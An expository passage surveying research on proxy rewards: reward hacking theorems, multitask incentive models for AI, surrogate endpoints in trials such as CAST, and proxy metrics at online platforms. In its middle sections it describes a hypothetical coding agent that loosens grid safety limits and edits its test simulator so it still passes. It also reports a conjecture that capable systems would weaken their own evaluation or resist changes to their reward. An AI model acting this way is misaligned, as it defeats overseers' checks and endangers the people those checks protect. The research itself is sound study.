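They then apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument. Asking a robot for coffee involves two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, but the designer thinks only of the first. Rewarding a self-driving car for arriving fast without speeding or crashing is fairly easy, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. If the only available reward for cooperative driving is unreliable, the designer may need to reward a fast arrival less than it is worth. They add that in some cases the designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

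This argument is an analogy that holds only in part, and no theorem about learning systems supports it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus on test scores was low because teachers already did some unrewarded teaching, which the bonus would displace. A car trained from random parameters has no cooperative driving to displace, but a car that first learned to imitate human drivers does have some, and leaving out the speed term might protect that driving.

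Weakening incentives also works differently for a program than for an employee. An employee whose bonuses fall by half works less, because effort is as tiring as before. But if a designer halves every term in a reward function, the ranking of the system's possible behaviours stays the same. To weaken an incentive, the designer has to change the terms relative to one another or limit how far training goes.

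### What is scarce for a program

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that an AI system has no preferences of its own. It also does not get tired, so it has no equivalent of the cost of effort c(a) in the economic models.

The multitask argument does not require the agent to dislike effort, however. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor did not mind how he divided his day, and the bonus for speed caused harm only because his hours were limited. For a learning system, the limited resource could be the computation it can use for an answer, its network's capacity, the space on a screen and viewers' attention, or physical resources such as energy and materials.

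Designers have more control over some of these resources than others. A company can buy more computing power, for example, but it cannot increase the time its users have each day. A resource forces a trade-off only when it is fully used, so a network with spare capacity may learn a second task without getting worse at the first. Anyone who applies the multitask argument to a learning system should therefore identify the scarce resource and show that the system is using all of it.

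### Attributes that the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build scarcity into their model. A state of the world s has L attributes, and a person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures resource use and also rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The person can include only J < L of the attributes in the proxy. The system then changes the state step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

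Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were not, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not have been final.

Everything in this proxy is valuable, so the model leaves out pure gaming. It also leaves out complements, such as better reading that improves class discussion, because more of one attribute always means less of another once the resources run out. This assumption lets Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concentrate on whether the losses on the omitted attributes exceed the gains on the rest.

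They illustrate the model with a social media feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a constraint that represents users' limited attention and the limited space in the interface. The designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

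Suppose the feed starts at 4 on every attribute and none can fall below 0. The squares add up to 64, so there is some slack. Suppose also that the system raises the two proxy attributes equally, and cuts the other two equally once the slack is gone.

| State of the feed | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
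| No slack left | 5.83 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Best possible feed | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

At first, optimising the proxy brings the feed close to the best possible one without reducing diversity or well-being. After that, total utility falls as the proxy rises, and it falls faster the higher the proxy goes. Raising the proxy from 11.7 to 14 lowers utility by 3.7 units, and the last 1 per cent of the proxy lowers it by almost another 1.9.

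Because no attribute can fall below zero, utility ends at most 1.9 units below the start. A feed that starts with lower utility can end up better off. If every attribute starts at 3, fully optimising the same proxy raises total utility from 12 to 14.1. Extra resources can also prevent a loss. If the limit on the squares rises from 100 to 128, revenue and engagement quality can reach 8 each, so a feed that started at 16 also ends at 16. However, the higher limit also raises the best possible utility to 22.6. At any limit, fully optimising this proxy achieves only 71 per cent of the best utility.

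### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition for much larger losses. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, ignoring the floors, and have utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility down to any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

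The proof resembles that of the first theorem. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can still cut an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy value. The highest possible proxy value is therefore greater than that of any state worth at least u, so a system that approaches it must eventually stay in states worth less than u.

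Diminishing returns can produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). Compactness holds if utility and resource use each add up across attributes, each attribute's resource use always rises at some minimum rate, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. It fails when one attribute can be exchanged for another at a constant favourable rate. If x + y cannot exceed 5 and utility is x + 2y, each unit that the system moves from x to y adds 1 to utility, so a system that maximises y does no harm however far it reduces x.

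The feed does not illustrate unlimited loss. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. A system that maximised this proxy would stop lowering diversity at zero even without floors, and utility would stay at 14.1. A two-feature example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates unlimited loss better. Utility is x + y, resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x. With a floor of 0 on y, the system ends at x = 4.25, with a utility of 4.25. If we lower the floor to −100, x rises by only 0.07, to 4.32, while utility falls to −95.7.

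Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it only shows what happens if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In his example with a floor of 0, someone who starts at x = y = 2 has a utility of 4 and gains slightly from the proxy. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. An S-shaped curve could squeeze x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The proxy would still lead from x = y = 3 to a worse state, but the compactness condition would no longer hold.

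He proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and any feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions require only a ranking of states, or part of one, so they apply even if utility has no meaningful units.

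Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the feed, a state with no well-being and 5.77 of everything else is worth 17.3, which is better than the start, so the condition fails. The proxy still does harm, leading to a state worth 14.1. Neth's results also cover only the long run, not how soon the decline begins.

### Harm without a shared resource

A proxy can also do serious harm when nothing is scarce. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected proxy reward. They call the objective consequentialist because the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

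In this model, performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold no higher than what a policy chosen in complete ignorance would achieve. A humanoid robot with random parameters falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. Catastrophe in the model requires an agent competent enough to reach extreme outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the number of outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

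Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information a proxy must contain about the true reward if performance is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between two weighted coins. One coin lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a much lower probability, roughly the performance of an agent that optimises an arbitrary reward. The division by p reflects the need to describe alternative safe outcomes, since describing only one does not help an agent that cannot reach it.

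Marklund and colleagues argue that the required amount of information is prohibitive, but that depends on the values of the threshold, the lower probability and p. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower probability is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is then 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photograph files. With p at one in a billion, it is 0.3 gigabytes. They reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. The theorem alone therefore cannot rule out a short safe specification, although a low minimum does not show that a short specification would be safe.

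The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. People and reward models, however, both generalise from similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward and argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help enough. They leave other kinds to future work.

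A second, more encouraging result concerns an agent that maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a set of baseline policies. The penalty corresponds to the cost of effort, and λ to the bonus rate. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any amount of information above zero, some proxy and some value of λ do better on average than the baseline, as long as the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It matches the early stage of the feed example, where moderate optimisation raised utility almost to its maximum. But it shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not that every proxy has a safe level of optimisation or how a designer could find one.

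### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask for the stronger guarantee that increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, a less valuable choice of rooms never scores higher than a more valuable one, because any difference in the proxy is at least 1 and the kitchen is worth only 1. The same reasoning applies when the proxy's weights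 are approximate. A proxy of 1 for every room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together but scores lower.

These proxies are safe only if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If it can also act at random, a proxy that omits the kitchen can rank two policies in the wrong order. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected value of 0.5. A robot that cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen every time has a lower expected proxy reward, 0.4, but a higher expected value, 1.4.

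Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose from all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is when the true reward is itself the same for every policy. The result also holds when the agent can choose only from policies that come close to the highest possible reward, or only from those that are nearly deterministic.

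A policy's expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each combination of situation and action, weighted by how often the policy produces that combination. When two such sums rank policies differently, there is always a small change in policy that raises one and lowers the other. The distortion model has the same geometry. With values f = (1, 1) and a measure g = (1, 0), one more unit of the first action and two fewer of the second raise the measure by 1 and lower the value by 1. If the agent can adjust its actions freely in every direction, any angle between f and g, however small, allows such a change.

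Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, as long as the policies do not all behave identically. The theorems apply to environments with finitely many situations and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Under their definition, a proxy can be hackable because of policies that the system may never learn. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet a policy that solved it and left the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable. A hackable proxy is one that could mislead some search for a better policy, but the theorems do not give the probability of that or the size of the loss.

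### Effective weights and the number of tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems in general. A system's output has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy or brevity, and its evaluation covers K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of computation among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The designer values dimension i at wᵢ and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ. Wang and Huang suppose that the system behaves as if it maximised quality with these effective weights:

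- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it does not cover

They call λ the alignment gap. It lies between 0 and 1 and describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's goal, drives the system's behaviour. (It is unrelated to the λ in Goldilocks' Law.) The distortion index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by wᵢ.

Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the designer would want, and normally puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that engineers can fix. But this conclusion is largely built into the assumptions. If K is below N and λ is above zero, the unevaluated dimensions have the lowest effective weights relative to their worth, so under a fixed budget they get less effort than the designer would want. The proof cannot show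 whether the alignment gap in real systems is large enough to matter.

Wang and Huang's way of counting dimensions is also questionable. They treat a single overall score as K = 1, however much the evaluator considers in producing it. But the designer's goal, Σwᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the quality of dimension i and wᵢ is its weight, is also a single number, and a score equal to it would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the score gives each dimension the right weight.

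The more original proposal is to calculate the distortion index before releasing a system. Engineers can often compute how a reward model's score responds to small changes in its input, whereas an employer cannot look inside a performance measure such as a supervisor's opinion. If the reward model gives pleasing the user more weight relative to accuracy than the designer would, the index predicts flattery. Because the reward model's input is text, the calculation still requires a way to measure accuracy and the other dimensions.

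With a fixed budget, only relative weights matter, so the system can underinvest in an evaluated dimension even when its index exceeds 1. Wang and Huang state that the system always overinvests in such a dimension. Suppose that three dimensions are each worth 1, λ is 0.5, and quality is the square root of effort, so that effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The evaluation rewards the first dimension at 10 and the second at 1.1, and does not cover the third. The second has an index of 1.05, but it receives only 3.5 per cent of the budget when it should receive a third, because the first takes nearly everything.

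Wang and Huang also claim that the problem gets worse as systems gain tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and a fraction α of the pairs of tools each add at least one more, because the system has to use the two tools together correctly. With T tools, N is then at least T + αT(T − 1)/2. If every pair adds a dimension, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. An evaluation of five dimensions per tool would cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100.

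The fall in coverage follows arithmetically from the assumption about pairs. Wang and Huang then cite their earlier proposition to infer that distortion must grow as coverage falls. That proposition compares the system's behaviour with the best possible behaviour at a given level of coverage. It does not compare different levels, and the inference can fail. For example, if the evaluation covered nothing, every effective weight would be (1 − λ)wᵢ, and the system would divide its effort perfectly.

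To see what the claim depends on, suppose again that every dimension is worth 1, λ is 0.5 and quality is the square root of effort, but that the evaluation covers only one dimension.

| Dimensions, N | Share not evaluated | Loss if the reward weight stays at 2 | Loss if the reward weight equals N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 75% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 10.6% | 44.5% |
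| 100 | 99% | 1.9% | 80.3% |

If the reward weight stays constant as the number of dimensions grows, the loss eventually shrinks, because the overrewarded dimension becomes a small part of the total and the system treats all the others equally. The loss becomes severe if the one evaluated dimension gains weight as dimensions are added. More tools may well make reward hacking worse, but the argument depends on how the reward weights change. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, though they report no such experiment.

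They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to spend resources on making its output harder to evaluate. Beyond that threshold, greater capability could make the designer worse off. Their argument is partial and rests on further assumptions about how the system could weaken the evaluation and what it would gain by doing so.

### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Rewards affect a learning system during training, when an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the reward. Developers often fix the parameters afterwards, and the system then runs without a reward. A feed-ranking system that learned from clicks will favour clickbait, but it need not contain anything like a desire for clicks. With fixed parameters, it would keep favouring clickbait even if users grew tired of it, whereas a system that pursued clicks would change its rankings.

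Skalse and colleagues define optimisation as a search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, so their result applies to training and does not cover what the trained system is trying to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems require the search to approach the highest possible proxy value, so training that stops early or gets stuck may leave the attributes the proxy omits well above their minimum values.

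Wang and Huang defend their model by arguing, as economists often do, that a system need not literally maximise anything as long as it behaves as if it did. They propose to test this by varying the system's budget and the cost of each dimension, and checking whether a single objective could explain its choices. They would estimate λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. Such a model makes predictions only if λ and the reward weights stay the same across situations. If researchers re-estimate them each time, the model can fit a great deal of behaviour after the fact.

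Used this way, an as-if model makes a prediction that researchers can test without knowing what happens inside the system. If a designer rewards one dimension more heavily and retrains the system, the system's behaviour on cases like those in training should shift towards that dimension and away from others that draw on the same scarce resource.

The prediction does not extend to unfamiliar situations, where two systems with the same training reward can behave differently. Unless training had already rewarded such behaviour, a system that deliberately weakens its own evaluation, as in Wang and Huang's conjecture, would be doing more than repeating what training reinforced. The same is true of systems that might resist changes to their reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these systems strongly strategic and describe their own discussion of them as speculative. Marklund and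 colleagues prove their catastrophe theorem for an agent that chooses the best policy for its proxy, and leave open when a system with fixed parameters would behave like such an agent.

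## When a surrogate outcome can stand in for a later one

In the models so far, problems arise because nobody measures some of the outcomes. Statisticians have studied a milder problem, in which the outcome can be measured, but too late to guide the decision. It can take years to learn whether a cancer drug lengthens life, and decades to learn how a change in class sizes affects earnings, but doctors and school boards have to decide much sooner. They judge the intervention by a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size or test scores. The later outcome is eventually observed for some people, so researchers can then check whether the intervention changed it in the direction the surrogate suggested.

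### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still mislead us about a treatment's effect on that outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the stricter standard that a surrogate should provide a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no association with the true outcome. In practice, this requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that the treatment W and the outcome Y are independent given the surrogate S.

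Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and we want to know whether it prevents deaths. For blood pressure to stand in for death, patients with the same blood pressure should be equally likely to die whether or not they take the drug. If the drug also damages the kidneys, patients who take it will die more often than their blood pressure suggests. This condition then fails, even if blood pressure predicts death well in everyone else. A surrogate is therefore valid for a particular treatment, or for treatments that work through the same pathway.

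To check the criterion, researchers need data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. Once they have those data, they no longer need a surrogate for that treatment, but they still need one for the next treatment, for which nobody has checked the criterion.

### The surrogate index

A treatment rarely affects a later outcome through one surrogate alone. Smaller classes, for instance, may raise later earnings partly through social skills that tests don't measure. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) therefore combine several short-term outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term one.

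Their method uses two sets of data. The experimental sample records who received the treatment and what happened to them in the short term. The observational sample records short-term and long-term outcomes for other people, but not who was treated. From the second sample, researchers estimate the average long-term outcome for people with given surrogates s and given characteristics x before treatment:

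μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The surrogate index is the later outcome predicted from the surrogates. Researchers compute it for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treatment and control groups. In the linear case, they multiply the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's regression coefficient and add up the results. For example, smaller classes might raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point is associated with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the graduation rate, and each reading point with a 1 percentage point rise, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

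The prediction equals the true average effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** In the experiment, chance alone decides who receives the treatment, apart from characteristics that the researchers can adjust for.
- **Surrogacy.** The surrogates together meet Prentice's criterion.
- **Comparability.** People with the same surrogates and characteristics have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both samples.

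Random assignment ensures that the first assumption holds. Surrogacy and comparability cannot be tested with the two samples, because neither sample contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues derive the error that results when either assumption fails. If surrogacy fails, the error is larger when the treatment has a large effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogates. If comparability fails, the error is small when the treatment barely changes the surrogates but can be large when it changes them strongly. The estimated effect of an intervention that strongly changes a surrogate therefore depends more on whether the old relationship between the surrogate and the outcome still holds.

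### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). Athey and colleagues tried to recover this result from the early quarters alone. They estimated the index from 13,725 people in three other places, using early employment, earnings and welfare receipt as surrogates.

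| Quarters of early data | Early effect on employment, in points | Effect predicted by the index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's benefits faded, so treating the effect over the first six quarters as the long-run effect would have overstated it by more than 5 points. The index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the long-run effect, but with only one quarter of data it was far too low.

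Because the full records existed, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Once they accounted for six quarters of surrogates, the treatment had almost no further association with long-run employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with similar early records, a gap three times its standard error. The estimate may have remained accurate because a gap of the same size in the treatment and control groups cancels when we subtract one from the other.

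The assumptions also contributed most of the precision. Without assuming surrogacy, six quarters of data could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. The test is also fairly easy, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the outcome they are supposed to predict, and nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, and this programme would add one entry.

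### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this the surrogate paradox and gives the example of a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

Survivors of a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce early extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether drugs that suppress those beats also save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients and randomly assigned only those patients to the drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate outcome, the suppression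 of extra beats.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped both drug arms. Journal Watch's summary of the final analysis gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a second trial, which continued to compare the third drug, moricizine, with its placebo.

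This is strong evidence that a surrogate can fail badly, because the trial randomly assigned the drugs and measured deaths. It does not show how often surrogates fail. The investigators limited their conclusion to patients with mild or no symptoms, and they could not explain why the drugs raised mortality.

A surrogate index can predict a gain from a policy that causes a loss. Suppose that in past data one unit of a surrogate goes with 0.8 units of the outcome. A new policy raises the surrogate by 10, so the index predicts a gain of 8. But the policy also lowers the outcome by 12 through a path that the surrogate does not reflect, so the true effect is 8 − 12 = −4. More of the same past data would make the prediction more precise but would not correct the error.

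A stronger version of the policy could help or hurt, depending on the unmeasured path. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes harm that is independent of the surrogate from harm that grows with it. If the harm stays at 12, a policy that raises the surrogate by 20 has a net effect of 16 − 12 = 4. If the harm is 1.2 per unit increase in the surrogate, the same policy has a net effect of 16 − 24 = −8. A single trial of the original policy is consistent with both cases.

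Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) considers unobserved traits that affect both short-term and long-term behaviour. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a service more this week and also keep their subscriptions longer. If such traits account for 0.5 of the 0.8 in the example, raising the surrogate by 10 adds only 3 to the outcome, and a separate harm of 4 would make the total effect negative.

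### Searching for whatever moves the surrogate

Under the multitask model, a surrogate that worked under old policies might fail once a system optimises it, because its past relationship with the later outcome is an average over the actions those policies happened to use. Suppose a video service can raise weekly viewing through better recommendations, which add 1 unit of long-run retention for each unit of viewing gained, or through constant notifications, which subtract 1. If past policies got nine tenths of their viewing gains from recommendations, each unit of viewing gained went with an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units of retention.

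A system that maximises viewing will favour whichever action raises it most easily. If 7 of 10 extra units of viewing come from notifications, retention changes by 3 − 7 = −4, while the index still predicts +8. The estimate of 0.8 was correct for the old mix of actions, but, as with Gibbons's accounting earnings, we cannot infer what each action contributes from a past correlation.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem, which one participant at an industry workshop called "metric gaming". A team finds that engagement on day 7 correlated with engagement on day 60 in past experiments, and then raises the day 7 figure by sending a notification every seven days.

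Using more surrogates can help. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate reduces the error, though a system that optimises both measures could still keep people on the site without selling them anything. Variation among past policies also helps. If one old policy had relied equally on recommendations and notifications, it would have increased viewing without changing retention, and the service would have had evidence that the source of the extra viewing mattered.

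Optimising a surrogate index can also work better than optimising an early result directly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the two approaches using revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen with the index detectably beat the status quo, but a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not. The study compared only a few policies, so it did not test what happens when a system repeatedly searches for new ways to raise the index.

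### How firms choose proxy metrics

Online platforms can study surrogates on a larger scale than medicine can, because large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Most of these experiments are A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. The tests typically last between three days and three months, but the platforms care about later outcomes, such as the number of daily users six months later.

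The workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most did not think that short-run and long-run effects commonly have opposite signs. The exceptions they named were changes to how a platform treats content quality (including in ranked feeds), aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily users by 7 per cent at first, but by only 2.5 per cent later. The experts suspected that published work overstates how often effects reverse, because reversals make interesting results. They agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce, so their consensus is informed opinion, and it comes from people whose employers already rely on short tests.

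*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares an index built from 14 days of data with the results after 63 days, for 1,098 test versions of personalisation algorithms at Netflix. The index used only early values of the long-term metric. The two methods gave the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 per cent had a significant positive effect after 63 days, and none had a significant harmful effect. The index identified 65 per cent of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results.

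The reported 95 per cent agreement needs some care. Zhang and colleagues report no significant effect for about 79 per cent of versions after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would agree with the 63-day results 79 per cent of the time. They also report no significant effect for about 86.5 per cent of versions with the index. If both shares are right, the two methods disagree on at least 7.5 per cent of versions, so they cannot agree on 95 per cent. The two results also share some random error, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

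Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are still worthwhile. If shorter tests find 65 per cent of the good versions, a firm needs about 53 per cent more tests to make the same gains, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. Their calculation assumes that running more tests does not change the kinds of products teams test. That assumption may fail if teams learn that launch decisions depend on two weeks of data and design products accordingly.

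Firms looking for new proxies often treat each past experiment as one data point and check whether the experiments that raised a candidate metric also raised the "north star", the metric they ultimately care about. Sigerson and colleagues warn that random error can make the two metrics appear related. If chance puts more active users in one group, both metrics look better there. Suppose the true effects on the proxy have a variance of 1 and no relation to the true effects on the north star. If sampling error adds 4 to the variance of the estimated proxy effects, and 4 to their covariance with the estimated north-star effects, the regression slope is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, the same as in the earlier example, even though the true effects are unrelated.

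One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and estimate the proxy effect from one half and the north-star effect from the other. The two errors are then independent, so the expected slope in this example falls to zero. Another remedy is to test decision rules directly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates what Netflix would have gained by applying different launch rules to 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests the researchers wanted to guide. Netflix adopted the new metric that did well and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

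The north star, the outcome a proxy stands in for, may itself be hard to measure. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, with profit during each experiment and the following four weeks as the north star. Profit was the least reliably measured of the 70 metrics. An existing correction for sampling error had worked well in simulations where the north star's reliability was between 0.976 and 0.999 on a scale up to 1, but none of the 70 metrics was that reliable. The paper does not claim that other platforms have the same problem. Profit over that period is also a stand-in for a longer-term goal, so a proxy that agrees with it may still not serve that goal.

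Firms can combine the proxy and the north star. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a rule that gives a weight a to the proxy and the rest to the north star, where a rises with the covariance between the true effects on the two metrics in past experiments. In the paper's simulations, blending produced better results than relying on either metric alone. Blending also keeps the north star in the decision if a new policy breaks the past relationship between the metrics, although a noisy north star with a small weight may not prevent a bad launch.

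Workshop experts preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, but few platforms have enough long experiments. A firm needs at least as many as its index has components. Firms also tend to stop clearly harmful tests early, so they have less evidence on whether surrogates work for harmful changes than for beneficial ones. Most participants thought a surrogate works well only for experiments like those it was learned from. A surrogate learned from notification tests can give misleading results for a ranking change, and it can become outdated even for notifications as teams try new ones.

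## Models of people who adapt to a scoring rule

A prediction can stop working because the people it describes learn how to raise it. Lenders, for example, look at how much of their credit limit borrowers use. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, points out that a consumer can lower this figure by spreading her spending over several cards, which leaves her just as likely to default. Paying off debt would also lower it, but that is improvement rather than gaming, because it raises her score by reducing her risk of default, which is what the score is meant to predict.

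Computer scientists call the study of how people adapt to a scoring rule "strategic classification", and their early models mostly treated every adaptation as unwanted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) objected in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that a rule whose scores nobody can influence prevents gaming but also gives nobody a reason to improve.

### Which kinds of effort a score can induce

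In this model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator cannot see the actions, only features that depend on them, such as test scores. Feature i has the value Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢxⱼ), where xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is how much that action contributes to the feature, and fᵢ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person divides their effort to get the highest score. The rule must be monotone, meaning that doing better on every feature never lowers the score.

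Their example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the internet. A unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to each mark, while a unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test mark only and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Dishonesty is therefore the quickest way to raise either mark. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the test counts for a share t of the grade, a unit of effort adds 2 to the grade through study, 3t through cheating and 3(1 − t) through copying. The student studies if t is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80 per cent, cheating adds 2.4, which is more than studying adds, so the student cheats.

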